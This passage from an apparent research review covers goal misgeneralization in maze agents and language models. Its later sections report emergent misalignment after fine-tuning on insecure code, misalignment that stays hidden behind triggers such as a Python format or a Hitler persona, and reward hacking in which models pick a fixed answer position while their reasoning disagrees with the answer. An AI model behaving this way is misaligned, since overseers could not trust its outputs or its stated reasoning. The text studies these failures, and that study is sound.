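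The researchers found these agents by searching a large set of results for anything unusual, so they were likely to find some. But they measured each preference over 1,000 mazes, so sampling error probably doesn't explain the large ones. If the true rate of a behaviour is one in 512 agents, a designer who trained ten would have only about a 2% chance of seeing it.

### How rare the counterexamples can be

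*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* examines how many distinguishing levels an agent needs in training, meaning levels where the proxy and the intended goal conflict. Its first theorem shows why a small share may not be enough. If the total reward in a level ranges from 0 to 1, an agent that pursues the proxy loses at most 1 in each distinguishing level. If 1% of training levels are distinguishing, the agent loses at most 0.01 on average. Training that stops at any policy within 0.01 of the best possible score could therefore stop at one that pursues the proxy.

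The theorem doesn't show that training will produce such an agent, because it doesn't account for which goals are easier to learn. The researchers investigated this with three games similar to those of Langosco and colleagues. They trained agents on randomly drawn levels, varying the share of distinguishing levels from 0.001% to 10%.

| Game | Proxy | Share of distinguishing levels needed |
|---|---|---|
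| Cheese in the Corner | Going to the corner | about 10% |
| Keys and Chests | Collecting too many keys | about 10% |
| Cheese on a Dish | Going to the dish | about 1% |

With smaller shares, the agents did well on ordinary levels but pursued the proxy on levels that distinguished it from the goal. The 2% share that greatly improved results in CoinRun falls within this range, so no single counter-evidence rate is safe for all of these games.

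Longer training helped somewhat. In Cheese on a Dish, agents trained with 0.1% distinguishing levels gradually stopped pursuing the dish after 200 million steps. At lower shares, even 1,500 million steps mostly failed to fix the problem. This is roughly what to expect if the number of counterexamples matters more than their rate, as it did for classifiers. At a share of 0.01%, 1,500 million steps would provide about as many distinguishing levels as 150 million steps at 0.1%, which wasn't enough either.

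### Making a cue louder

Cheese on a Dish also provides a direct test of salience. The agent's input is a stack of 15-by-15 grids of ones and zeros rather than a colour image, with separate grids marking the walls, the mouse and the cheese. The main experiments used six identical grids to mark the dish, to encourage the agent to favour it. The copies work like amplification in Hermann and colleagues' experiments with classifiers. For the first layer of the network, six copies are equivalent to multiplying the signal by √6, or about 2.4.

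The researchers then varied the number of dish grids. With one dish grid, the cheese and the dish were equally prominent in the input, and agents often learned to pursue the cheese even when distinguishing levels were rare. Adding more dish grids made agents trained on random levels much more likely to pursue the dish.

This is stronger evidence than the colour experiments that salience matters, because the researchers set salience in advance and changed nothing else about the game.

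The number of copies can't be used to compare different kinds of cue, however. The corner proxy was harder to dislodge than the dish, even though the corner has no grid of its own. The games also differ in that touching the dish ends a level, whereas a mouse that reaches an empty corner can keep moving and may still find the cheese.

### Choosing levels by regret

A designer can have the training method search for levels where the agent does badly, rather than wait for counterexamples to turn up. An agent's *regret* on a level is the best possible score minus the score it gets. Suppose an agent that pursues the proxy has a regret of 0 on ordinary levels and 0.8 on levels that distinguish the proxy from the intended goal. If 0.1% of levels are distinguishing, its average regret is 0.0008, which is easy to overlook. If an adversary chooses the levels with the highest regret, the average is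 0.8.

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* proves that an agent trained well enough against a perfect adversary can't have this problem. If the agent's highest expected regret is within ε of the lowest possible, its score on any mixture of the available levels is within ε of the best possible score for that mixture. This holds even if the designer doesn't know what the proxy is.

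Real methods only approximate this adversary. PLR stores levels on which the agent has recently had high regret and trains the agent on them. ACCEL also makes small changes to the stored levels, such as adding or removing walls. In the main experiments, these changes couldn't turn an ordinary level into a distinguishing one, but they could produce many variations of a distinguishing level ACCEL had already found.

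In Cheese in the Corner, every regret-based method worked when 1% of levels were distinguishing, while training on random levels needed about 10%. With exact regret values, ACCEL worked well in all three games even when only one level in 100,000 was distinguishing. Extra copies of the dish grid made little difference to the regret-based methods. The dish was just as salient, but the agent trained on far more levels where going for it failed.

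These methods depend on good estimates of regret. The exact values came from an algorithm written for each game, which wouldn't be available for most tasks. The practical alternative estimates regret as the agent's best score so far on a level minus its latest average score. If the agent has never found the cheese in a level, this estimate is zero, just as it would be if the cheese were unreachable. The method can then discard the levels the agent most needs to train on.

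In Keys and Chests, agents rarely score high by chance on distinguishing levels, because those levels have few chests. ACCEL with estimated regret did worse in this game than training on random levels.

Choosing levels where the agent scores badly is simpler, but it rewards the adversary for finding impossible levels. In Cheese in the Corner, the cheese was unreachable in about 80% of the levels this method stored for most training mixtures, and the agents didn't learn to do well even on ordinary levels.

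Neither PLR nor the main version of ACCEL can create distinguishing levels if none appear in training. A version of ACCEL whose edits could move the cheese did work when the original mixture contained none. The designer therefore needs a way to generate such levels, and the reward must be correct in them.

Even the agents that did well could pursue the intended goal in most places and still fail in others. When one agent from each kind of training was tested in a single maze with the cheese in 122 different positions, some of those trained with regret-based methods failed at certain positions.

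### Cues for robots and tool use

More recent work looks for the same problem in agents that follow written instructions. *When Listening Becomes Easier* (2026) studies robots that should act on an instruction but may respond to an irrelevant visual cue that accompanied it in training. The test pairs each instruction with the cue from a different task, then separately measures how often the robot attempts the task suggested by the cue and how often it succeeds at the instructed one.

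*Spurious Tool Use* (2026) used reinforcement learning to train language models to use tools, and found that the models could learn to choose a tool because of a superficial cue in the prompt, whether or not the task needed the tool. The effect was stronger when the cue and the task were more closely correlated, and it largely disappeared below a correlation of about 80%. If that figure is the share of training tasks in which the cue and the tool go together, removing the effect took about 20% counterexamples, more than in any of the mazes.

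The effect also depended on how closely the cue's meaning was related to the tool, which suggests that a cue's salience can come from what a model already knows as well as from how visible the cue is. Better tool use may also make an agent more vulnerable, possibly because a model that can't yet use a tool successfully earns little reward for choosing it, so the cue wouldn't predict reward.

The paper reports that rewarding the agent for using tools only when necessary, as judged by another language model, removed the effect without making the agent worse at its tasks. With this reward, the agent gets evidence against the cue at the step where the cue misleads it, instead of inferring it from the outcome of the whole task.

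## Predicting an agent's preferences from its training history

Most of the maze and platform-game experiments trained an agent on one goal and then tested which cue it had adopted. Brown and Young also trained agents on two goals, one after the other, and tried to predict the agents' preferences from the sequence of goals. They chose this design because developers train current AI systems in several stages, and researchers know little about how early stages affect what a system pursues after later ones.

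### The agents and their tests

Each agent had to find a coloured shape in an 8-by-8 maze. The shape was a cross, plus, ring or diamond, coloured black, red or blue. Reaching it earned a reward of 1 and ended the episode. Each earlier step gave a reward of -0.1, and the agent had at most 200 steps. The goal stayed the same throughout a training stage, so its colour and shape predicted the reward equally well.

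Brown and Young trained one agent on each of the 12 possible objects, using PPO for 3 million steps. They then trained copies of each agent for another 3 million steps on each of the eight red or black objects. They left out blue in the second stage because red and blue each use one colour channel, so swapping them should make no difference. They analysed the behaviour of the resulting 108 agents (12 + 96). To build a predictive model, they added 190 agents whose training included a distractor, a second object with no effect on the reward, for a total of 298.

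The tests used 24 objects, some with a new goal colour (green) or a new shape (a circle or a hollow diamond). Each agent faced all 276 pairs of objects, in 100 mazes per pair. The researchers recorded how often the agent reached each object first and how often it reached neither.

### Consistent preferences

Nothing in training required an agent's choices between unfamiliar objects to be consistent. It could have preferred a red ring to a blue cross, the blue cross to a green plus, and the green plus to the red ring. To test for consistency, the researchers gave each object an Elo score, the kind of rating used in chess. If A and B have scores V_A and V_B, the agent should choose A with probability

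1 / (1 + 10^(−(V_A − V_B)/400))

A 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds, or a probability of about 91%. The researchers also treated "reaches nothing" as a competitor and set its score to zero, so a negative score means the agent is more likely to run out of time than to reach the object.

They fitted each agent's scores to three quarters of its pairs and predicted which object it would reach more often in the remaining pairs. The predictions were right 89.73% of the time, excluding near-ties. So 24 scores summarize an agent's behaviour on 276 pairs well, much as one strength per feature summarized the contests between features of text. But the scores come from the agent's own choices, so this accuracy shows that its preferences are consistent, not that they could have been predicted from its training.

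### What the agents preferred

Brown and Young measured how much an agent valued a feature by averaging the agent's scores over all objects with that feature. Among agents trained on a single goal, shape usually mattered more than colour. The cross had the strongest influence and black the weakest. Black was also the colour of the maze walls, and agents trained on black goals mostly went for objects of the same shape as their goal.

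However, the preference for shape depended on which shape the agent was trained on. An agent trained on a red cross strongly preferred crosses to red objects, while one trained on a red diamond strongly preferred red objects and had only a weak preference for diamonds.

Early preferences also persisted. An agent trained on a blue object and then on a red cross still strongly preferred blue objects and objects with the first goal's shape, although neither feature had earned any reward in the second stage. Across the two-stage agents without distractors, features that appeared only in the first goal had much higher scores than in similar agents that had never trained on them. Agents trained on a greater variety of features pursued more objects, though the average score was usually still negative.

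When the two goals shared a feature, the second stage strengthened the preference for that feature and weakened learning of the new feature. For example, an agent trained on another red object before a red cross valued red more and crosses much less than an agent trained only on the red cross. Reversing the order of two goals could therefore greatly change an agent's final preferences if the goals shared a feature, but it had little effect if they didn't.

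The training curves suggest why the shared feature hinders further learning. When the goal changed, agents' reward often dropped, then recovered quickly. Some agents had no drop because the new goal had a feature they already pursued. Such an agent succeeds immediately, so it has little pressure to learn anything else about the new goal. Brown and Young compare this effect to gradient starvation.

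### Latent policy gradients

The researchers use a model called *latent policy gradients* to try to predict these preferences from the goals alone. It replaces the real agents' 4.8 million parameters with ten numbers, w, and simulates how training would change w.

A list φ of ten ones and zeros describes each object, with a one for each of the four colours and six shapes that the object has. The object's value to the agent is

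v = φ · Sw

where S is the *saliency matrix*, a 10-by-10 table that is the same for every agent. It determines how much training on a goal changes the value of each of its features, and it also lets training on one feature change the value of another. The value of an object is the sum of the values of its colour and its shape.

If the maze contains only one object, of value v, the model predicts that the agent will reach it with probability p = e^v/(1 + e^v). With two objects of values v₁ and v₂, the probabilities of reaching the first, the second or neither are proportional to e^(v₁), e^(v₂) and 1.

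Simulated training adjusts w to increase

J = p + τh(p)

where h(p) = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p) is the *entropy* of the outcome, which is highest when p is 50%. Without the entropy term, the value of the goal would keep growing. With it, v stops at 1/τ. The fitted value of τ is 0.698, so v stops at about 1.43 and the model expects a fully trained agent to reach its goal about 81% of the time.

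At each step, w changes in proportion to

(1 − τv) p(1 − p) Sᵀφ

The factor p(1 − p) is the same learning signal as in the earlier comparison of agents with classifiers, and Sᵀ is S with its rows and columns swapped. The direction Sᵀφ depends only on the goal, so w moves in a straight line until v reaches 1/τ. If a stage starts at w₀ and has no distractor, it therefore ends at

w = w₀ + [(1/τ − φ · Sw₀) / |Sᵀφ|²] Sᵀφ

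The numerator is how far the goal's value still has to rise. Geometrically, each stage projects w onto the set of points where the goal's value is 1/τ, and the next stage starts from there. The simulation takes only 100 steps per stage, so the formula is an approximation. A distractor also changes the direction in which w moves.

### A worked example

Suppose that shapes have a saliency of 2 and colours have a saliency of 1, that no feature affects another, and that τ is 1. An agent starts with w at zero and trains on a red cross. For the cross and red features, Sᵀφ is (2, 1), whose squared length is 5, so w ends at (0.4, 0.2). Multiplying by S gives values of 0.8 for the cross and 0.2 for red, so the cross carries 80% of the goal's value.

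A feature that is twice as salient as another has four times the effect on the value, because saliency determines both how far the feature's number in w moves and how much that number then adds to the value. Amplification had the same squared effect in linear classifiers.

The table applies the formula to agents trained on two goals.

| Training | Value of cross | Value of red | Value of the other feature |
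|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross only | 0.80 | 0.20 | none |
| Blue cross, then red cross | 0.96 | 0.04 | blue, 0.20 |
| Red plus, then red cross | 0.64 | 0.36 | plus, 0.80 |
| Red cross, then red plus | 0.80 | 0.36 | plus, 0.64 |

In the second row, the agent already gives the red cross a value of 0.8 because it is a cross, so only 0.2 is left to learn. Most of that goes to the cross, and red ends with a fifth of the value it would have had without the first stage. Blue keeps its full value because nothing in the second stage changes it. The last two rows differ only in the order of the goals, and in both, the shape from the first goal ends up with the higher value. Order would make no difference if the goals had nothing in common. The simple formula reproduces all the main effects of the second stage.

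Psychologists had found similar effects in animals long before. If an animal has learned that a tone predicts food, it learns little about a light later added to the tone. The Rescorla-Wagner model of 1972 explains this "blocking" by making learning depend on the gap between the actual reward and the reward that all the cues together predict. Brown and Young based their method partly on that model.

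### The fitted saliencies

The real saliency matrix also has entries that link different features. Multiplying S by Sᵀ gives a table whose diagonal shows how strongly each feature drives generalization. The cross scores 8.9, the ring and the plus 6.1 each, blue 4.8, red 4.5, the diamond 3.5 and black 1.6. Applying the formula to these scores and the links between features gives the following shares for an agent that starts from zero.

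| Training goal | Colour's share of the value | Shape's share of the value |
|---|---|---|
| Red cross | 33% | 67% |
| Red diamond | 56% | 44% |
| Black cross | 13% | 87% |
| Black diamond | 36% | 64% |

The model therefore predicts that the agent trained on a red diamond will prefer red, while the one trained on a red cross will prefer crosses. Shape outweighs colour on average, but red and blue both outweigh the diamond. Colour does badly partly because one of the three training colours matched the walls.

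The links between features also affect shapes the agent has never seen. Training on a red diamond gives the circle feature about 18% of the goal's value, perhaps because circles and diamonds look similar when drawn at 16 by 16 pixels. Training on a red cross gives the ring feature a slightly negative value.

### How well the model predicts

The model has 57 fitted parameters: τ, the starting value of w, and the 55 entries of S that can be nonzero. The researchers adjusted them until the simulated agents' choices matched the real agents' choices as closely as possible. They measured the error with the *KL divergence*, which is zero when the predicted probabilities of the three outcomes equal the observed ones.

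They compared the model with several simpler versions. In one test, they fitted each version to three quarters of the agents and predicted the preferences of the rest. In another, they fitted each version to agents trained on a single goal and predicted the preferences of agents trained on two.

| Version | Fitted numbers | Error on held-out agents | Error on two-stage agents after fitting to single-stage ones |
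|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 57 | 0.153 | 0.185 |
| Ignores the order of the goals | 57 | 0.155 | 0.202 |
| No links between features | 12 | 0.179 | 0.207 |
| Uses only the last goal | 57 | 0.207 | 0.264 |
| Equal probability for each outcome | 0 | 0.368 | 0.378 |

The version that ignores order does almost as well as the full model on held-out agents. Brown and Young conclude that order effects are real but account for little of the variation in preferences, and that the model may not capture them fully.

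The last column gives a cleaner comparison. Ignoring order or earlier goals should make no difference for agents with only one goal, so three of the versions learn essentially the same saliencies and differ only in how they apply them to a second stage. Accounting for the first goal reduces the error from 0.264 to 0.202, and also accounting for order reduces it to 0.185. Knowing which goals an agent trained on therefore helps much more than knowing their order, though knowing the order still helps.

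To find how low the error could go, the researchers fitted values directly to each agent's own choices. The error was 0.125 with a separate value for every feature and 0.092 with a separate value for every object. The full model, fitted to all the agents, has an error of 0.151. The difference between 0.092 and 0.125 comes from assuming that an object's value is the sum of its colour and shape values, and the slightly smaller difference between 0.125 and 0.151 comes from having to work out the values from the training history. A version that allowed combinations of features did worse than the full model, but it also left out the links between different features in S, so it doesn't show that combinations are unimportant.

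The model correctly predicted which object an agent reached more often for 87.7% of pairs, again excluding near-ties. When the researchers also excluded episodes in which the agent reached neither object, accuracy fell to 79.0%. This figure is more comparable to the 89.73% for the Elo scores, which also predict only the choice between the two objects. Both of the model's figures come from agents that the researchers used to fit it, although its error on held-out agents was only slightly higher.

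### Predictions for new sequences, not new features

The forecasts for held-out agents count as advance predictions because they use only the sequence of goals and measurements from earlier training runs. The test on two-stage agents is especially useful because the model must predict the result of a kind of training that was absent from the data used to fit it. In a similar test, a model fitted to agents trained without distractors had an error of 0.154 on agents trained with them.

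The researchers inferred the saliencies from the behaviour of trained agents rather than measuring them with probes on an untrained network, so the saliencies are not advance predictions. If a designer added a triangle to the mazes, nobody could use the model to predict how salient it would be until someone had trained or tested agents with triangles. The strength scores for features of text had the same problem.

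A designer might be able to predict the preferences before training any agents by measuring how easily a probe can decode each colour and shape from the untrained network, or how far each one shifts the network's activations. This would work if those measurements matched the fitted saliencies, but Brown and Young don't report such a comparison.

There are also fewer independent tests than agents. The researchers trained each agent with only one random seed, although changing the seed alone had altered preferences in earlier mazes. Each of the 12 single-stage agents was the starting point for eight others. If a single-stage agent had an unusual preference because of its seed, the model could attribute that preference to the feature and then correctly predict it in the eight agents trained from that one.

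The researchers argue that many similar training sequences partly make up for using one seed. The saliencies offer some support, since red and blue should be equally salient by symmetry and their fitted values are close. But repeating the same sequences with new seeds would be a better test.

All the agents used the same small convolutional network, the same training algorithm and the same kind of maze. The method doesn't depend on any of these, but the saliencies might. It's also unclear whether the values of features would add up when the goals are less clear-cut than coloured shapes.

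### Why shape mattered more here than in earlier mazes

In Langosco and colleagues' mazes, an agent trained on a yellow line usually chose a yellow gem over a red line, so colour seemed to matter more than shape. Brown and Young found the opposite and attributed it to convolutional networks' known bias towards shape.

The research cited for that explanation gives it only limited support. In *Cognitive Psychology for Deep Neural Networks*, Ritter, Barrett and colleagues (2017) tested a network trained to classify ImageNet photographs. They measured which of two objects the network treated as more similar to a third, one with the same shape or one with the same colour. It matched by shape 68% of the time with images from psychology experiments and 97% of the time with photographs of everyday objects. But training on ImageNet may have taught the network to use shape, and the strength of the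 preference varied greatly between random seeds.

*Learning Inductive Biases with Simple Neural Networks* (Feinman and Lake, 2018) likewise describes a preference for shape that develops after as few as three examples of each of four kinds of object. The maze agents started with random weights and saw only one rewarded object. Scimeca and colleagues' classifiers are a closer comparison, because colour and shape were equally predictive in their training data. Their convolutional network relied mainly on colour.

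More recent evidence also suggests that no single ranking of features applies to all convolutional networks. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, removed one kind of information at a time from photographs. An ordinary ResNet-50 kept 80% of its accuracy when they smoothed away texture, but only 28% when they cut each image into a 6-by-6 grid and shuffled the pieces, which destroys the shapes of small parts. A ResNet-50 trained with newer methods kept 62% after the same shuffling. Networks for ordinary photographs relied most on shape, while those for medical images relied more on colour and those for satellite and aerial images relied more on texture.

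Burgert and colleagues warn that tests which put two cues in conflict may show which cue is more salient in the test images rather than which one a network normally relies on. All the maze experiments used such tests, so details of the objects' appearance could have affected the results.

Object size is one such detail. In the largest of the original mazes, the objects took up only one to four pixels of the agent's input when they were visible at all, too few to show a shape clearly. Brown and Young gave each object a 16-by-16-pixel square. But size can't be the whole explanation, because agents still usually preferred the yellow gem to the red line in Ramanauskas and Şimşek's simplified mazes, where shapes were clearly visible.

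In those simplified mazes, much of the apparent colour preference came from the colour channel an agent used to detect its goal. When Ramanauskas and Şimşek switched from a black background to a grey one, every line was visible in all three channels, and the difference between the tests with red and green lines disappeared. Brown and Young's mazes had black walls, so the open floor was some other colour. If the floor was light, red and blue objects would both appear as dark marks in the green channel, so an agent could recognize a familiar shape in a new colour.

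The choice of shapes and colours probably matters too. If Brown and Young had tested only red and blue diamonds, they might have concluded that colour matters more than shape. Conversely, one agent that Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained on a yellow line preferred green and red lines to a yellow gem, so it seems to have learned something about shape. The two groups also used different convolutional networks.

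Nobody has yet varied these factors one at a time, so it isn't clear how much each contributes. Researchers could test the channel-based explanation by training agents on the same objects with black, grey and white floors. If the background changes the fitted saliencies, a designer will need to remeasure them for each new environment, even when the goals stay the same.

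## Which explanation language models adopt in post-training

In *post-training*, developers turn a model trained on general text into an assistant. The competing explanations of the training data can be much broader than a colour or a shape. For example, a set of harmful answers to medical questions fits both "give bad medical advice" and "be harmful", but the two rules lead to different behaviour on every other topic.

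### Harmful in general or harmful here

Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks in which every answer contained an undisclosed security vulnerability. The model then wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time on new coding tasks. It also gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions 20% of the time, for instance by praising Nazi ideology, while the original model never did. The researchers call this *emergent misalignment*.

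The training data fit two explanations, that the model should be harmful only in code or that it should be harmful in general. GPT-4o only partly adopted the general explanation, since it still gave acceptable answers to most of the unrelated questions. GPT-4.1 gave unacceptable answers to these questions about 50% of the time and some weaker models almost never did, so nobody could have predicted the outcome from the data alone.

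In a control experiment, the answers contained the same insecure code, but the user had asked for it, for example to teach a class. Models trained on these answers showed no comparable misalignment on the standard questions. The request adds a third explanation, "do what the user asks", which fits the data without harmful intent.

Betley and colleagues also tested an open model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, every ten steps during fine-tuning. Models trained on insecure code began to differ from those trained on secure code before step 40 on coding tasks, but only after about step 40 on the misalignment questions. Both explanations predict insecure code on coding tasks, so this order doesn't show that the model learned the narrow explanation first. It does mean that stopping training early is unlikely to keep the coding behaviour and avoid the misalignment.

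### Why the general solution is easier to learn

In *narrow misalignment is hard emergent misalignment is easy*, Soligo and Turner investigated why models generalize so broadly by comparing a model trained to adopt the narrow explanation with one that had adopted the general explanation. Ordinary fine-tuning on 6,000 examples of bad medical advice produced a model that gave bad advice on about 60% of medical questions and misaligned answers to about 40% of general questions.

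The first attempt to train a narrow model mixed bad medical advice with good advice on other topics. The good advice is evidence against "be harmful", but the model still became broadly misaligned when only a sixth of the data was bad advice. At one part bad advice to twelve parts good, general misalignment fell to 0%, but the model also gave bad medical advice less than 5% of the time. By contrast, a few per cent of counterexamples changed the outcome in many of the classifier experiments.

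A penalty on changes outside medicine worked better. The loss became

loss on bad medical advice + β × (KL divergence from the original model on other topics)

where β sets the size of the penalty. The best narrow models gave bad medical advice up to 65% of the time and no misaligned answers to the general questions.

The researchers did this in three ways, each of which changed only layer 24 of a 48-layer model. In one, they trained a steering vector, a list of numbers added to the model's internal representation. In the other two, they trained LoRA adapters, which are small sets of added weights. One adapter had the least possible capacity (rank 1) and the other had more (rank 32). For each method, they compared the narrow and general solutions on two properties.

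**Efficiency** is how low a loss a solution reaches for the size of its parameters. The researchers scaled the trained parameters up and down and recorded the loss on the medical data at each size. The general solution always reached a lower minimum loss, usually at a smaller size.

**Stability** is how well the solution survives random changes. They replaced the trained parameters x with

x′ = √(1 − ε²) x + εy

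where y is random noise at right angles to x and ε sets how much of it to add. The loss of the narrow solution rose faster in all three set-ups. When the researchers removed the penalty and kept training, the narrow models also drifted back to the general solution.

The general solution also changed the model's outputs more. Even on medical questions, its KL divergence from the original model was about twice that of the narrow solution. Similarly, in the neural tangent kernel account, a network fits a feature quickly when a small change in parameters produces a large change in output, though Soligo and Turner didn't compute a kernel.

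The design made part of the result predictable. Training found the general solution by minimizing the medical loss alone, whereas the narrow solution also had to satisfy a penalty, and adding a constraint can't lower the best achievable loss. But if limiting the harm to medicine had left the loss unchanged, there would have been no reason for the narrow models to drift back.

It is less clear why limiting the harm to medical questions should make a model perform worse. A reader of the post asked why a model that is harmful everywhere would be better at giving bad medical advice. One of the researchers replied that a narrow model has to distinguish medical questions from others, and that cross-entropy penalizes occasional mistakes heavily. Suppose a general model gives the bad answer a probability of 60% on every medical question, for a loss of 0.51. A narrow model gives it 80% on nine questions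 out of ten but only 1% on the tenth, which it fails to recognize as medical. The narrow model's average loss is higher, at 0.66, even though it gives the bad answer a higher probability on average. The reader objected that models are good at recognizing medical questions and could treat doubtful ones as medical. The researchers hadn't tested the explanation.

Another reader pointed out that GPT-4o wrote the bad advice under a short prompt asking for subtle misalignment, and a model may reproduce the effect of such a prompt more easily than it learns a conditional rule. This resembles the description-length account, in which a model adopts the explanation with the shorter description.

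Soligo and Turner measured efficiency and stability on trained models, after they already knew that ordinary fine-tuning leads to the general solution. Their measurements help explain that outcome but didn't predict it. Using them to predict the outcome for a new pair of dispositions would require training both solutions first, and the ordinary fine-tuning run would already show which one the model adopts.

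### Naming the unwanted behaviour

If an explicit request can make insecure code look harmless, a designer could add one on purpose. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) prefixed the training examples with an instruction asking for the unwanted trait, then removed the instruction at test time.

In the simplest experiment, GPT-4.1 fine-tuned on maths answers written in Spanish and in capitals learned both habits and applied them to unrelated questions. When every training example began with "You always speak in Spanish", the model afterwards answered in English, still often in capitals. An instruction about capitals instead suppressed the capitals but not the Spanish. Training examples with the Spanish instruction fit two explanations, that the model should always write Spanish or that it should do so only when told to, and the model adopted the second.

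They suggest that the instruction makes the trait less surprising, which reduces the pressure on the model to change its behaviour in general. The cross-entropy formula gives a rough size for this effect. Suppose the model would begin an answer in Spanish with a probability of 1% without the instruction and 95% with it. The error then falls from 0.99 to 0.05, so the push towards Spanish is about a twentieth as strong.

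The meaning of the instruction also matters. After Tan and colleagues taught a smaller model that a persona called Bob speaks Spanish, the instruction "You are Bob" worked about as well as naming Spanish directly. The matching instruction for Alice, a persona who writes in capitals, had a weaker effect.

The method also works on emergent misalignment. Models trained on insecure code with "You are a malicious, evil assistant" in front of every example kept writing insecure code but rarely gave misaligned answers elsewhere. The same sentence worked for two other datasets, one of reward hacking (earning a high score without doing the task as intended) and one of odd but harmless tastes in art and music. For insecure code, an instruction saying that the model's code often contains subtle errors also worked, but a similarly worded one that didn't mention errors had no such effect.

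In a separate paper with the same short title, *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) tested the method on a proxy of the kind that classifiers adopt. They trained Llama 3 8B Instruct to score restaurant reviews from 0 to 4, using data in which reviews that mentioned ambiance always scored 3 or 4 and all others scored 2 or less. The model could fit this data by judging sentiment or by looking for mentions of ambiance. After ordinary training, it did badly on test reviews where the correlation was reversed. When the training prompt included an instruction to give higher scores to reviews that mention ambiance, the model recovered most of the lost accuracy. Prompts about an unrelated concept, such as shoe size, were much less effective.

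In the classifier contests, naming the intended feature moved fine-tuning towards that feature. Naming the proxy has the opposite effect here and moves the model away from the proxy. The difference is that the researchers here remove the instruction before testing.

Before fine-tuning, Wichers and colleagues also measured how strongly each candidate prompt brought out the unwanted behaviour in the original model, then compared this with how well the prompt worked in training. The correlation was 0.90 for the restaurant reviews, 0.69 for toxic replies on Reddit, and 0.57 both for agreeing with users' wrong answers and for reward hacking with Mixtral. These figures include neutral and unrelated prompts, which should make a correlation easier to find. The measurement did not help with Qwen 2 7B base, because none of the prompts made that model cheat before training. The measurement predicts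 which prompt will change the explanation a model adopts, but it does not predict which explanation the model would adopt without a prompt.

### Explanations that stay behind a trigger

Training a model to misbehave "only when told to" still teaches it to misbehave. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) looked for contexts that bring the behaviour back. They fine-tuned two models on mixtures of insecure code and ordinary helpful chat, then asked them the standard questions with and without a system prompt telling them to format answers as Python strings.

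| Model | Insecure code in the mixture | Misaligned, standard questions | Misaligned, Python format |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 20% | below 0.4% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o | 90% | below 0.4% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 20% | below 2.1% | 31.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 90% | below 2.1% | 43.3% |

The mixture is evidence against "be harmful everywhere" but is consistent with both "write insecure code" and "be harmful whenever the context looks like code". The models partly adopted the last explanation. The harm was still broad, since the questions were unrelated to programming.

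Training on recipes gave a similar result. When a fifth of the training recipes were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient and the rest were safe dishes without fish, GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to the ordinary questions. When the researchers changed the road trip in "I feel bored on a road trip" to a fishing trip, 8.7% of answers were misaligned.

Making ordinary chat a tenth of the training data was enough to eliminate misaligned answers to the standard questions here, whereas Soligo and Turner's model became broadly misaligned even when five-sixths of its data was good advice. This difference may be because code looks so unlike chat that the model can easily learn the condition. But the model also learned the condition for fish recipes, which look much like other recipes. The experiments also used different models, so this comparison can't settle the question.

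Later training on good data did not fully remove the misalignment. After 10,000 examples of helpful chat, a GPT-4o model first trained on insecure code was almost never misaligned on the standard questions, but it still gave misaligned answers 0.41% of the time in the Python format. Brown and Young found that early goals also persisted in maze agents, much more strongly. Some of the models Soligo and Turner trained with a weak penalty seemed to have learned only the narrow solution, but became generally misaligned when the researchers scaled up the trained parameters.

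An inoculation instruction can itself become a trigger for the behavior it was meant to prevent. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 3,000 harmless examples and 90 answers that matched Hitler's biography, all to questions that asked for an unusual answer format. When asked its name in that format, the model claimed to be Hitler 31% of the time. Training with the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" largely prevented this in nine of ten models. But when that instruction was present at test time, those nine models claimed to be Hitler almost every time. The instruction "Never adopt any unexpected characters" also brought the persona back at a substantial rate.

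If the models had learned to follow the instruction, the opposite instruction should have suppressed the persona. They seem to have responded partly to the wording, which accompanied the behaviour in training as reliably as the meaning did. The wording became a proxy for the meaning, which the designer had intended to control the behaviour.

The condition a model learns also depends on which model wrote the training answers. When GPT-4.1 trained on deliberately wrong trivia answers from another model, the inoculation prompt later triggered misalignment in 21.6% of answers. The rate fell to 11.6% when GPT-4.1 trained on its own wrong answers, and similar or opposite prompts no longer had any effect. For DeepSeek-V3.1, including written reasoning in the training answers lowered the rate from 6.3% to 3.1%.

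### When a reward fits two explanations

All of these experiments used supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to imitate given answers. Dubiński and colleagues also describe earlier reinforcement learning experiments at Anthropic, in which models learned to cheat for reward and became broadly misaligned. Safety training on chat-like prompts removed the misalignment in chats, but up to 70% of it remained in some tests where the model acted as an agent. The safety training was consistent with both behaving well everywhere and behaving well only in chats, and the models partly adopted the second explanation.

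In *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*, Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar (2026) turned 1,266 maths problems into multiple-choice questions and always made A the correct option. The reward therefore had exactly two obvious explanations, since a model could earn it in full by solving the problem or by picking A. The researchers trained ten models from three families with GRPO, which samples several answers to each question and reinforces those that earn more than the group's average.

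Many models picked A. On test questions with shuffled options, Qwen2.5 1.5B chose A 99% of the time and scored 26%, about chance. The same model scored 67% after training on shuffled options. Larger Qwen2.5 models kept solving the problems under the same reward.

Some models that picked A could still do the maths. The table shows how often a model's written reasoning supported the correct answer but it chose the wrong option, as judged by another language model.

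| Model | Trained on shuffled options | Trained with A always correct |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 22% | 17% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 11% | 43% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 6% | 66% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 4% | 10% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 3% | 5% |

The exact rates are uncertain, because a check that looked only for the correct number in the reasoning gave 19% for the 3B model instead of 66%. By either measure, the model often solved the problem but didn't use the solution to choose its answer. The reward depended only on the format and the chosen letter, so nothing in training tied the choice to the reasoning.

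GRPO may explain why the larger models resisted. If a model already solves a problem on every attempt, all its answers earn the same reward, so none gets reinforced and nothing pushes the model to learn about position. However, Llama 3.1 8B fell from 82% accuracy to 31%, so the ability to solve most of the problems did not protect it. Mishra and colleagues conclude that researchers have to measure susceptibility during training rather than infer it from the original model's accuracy.

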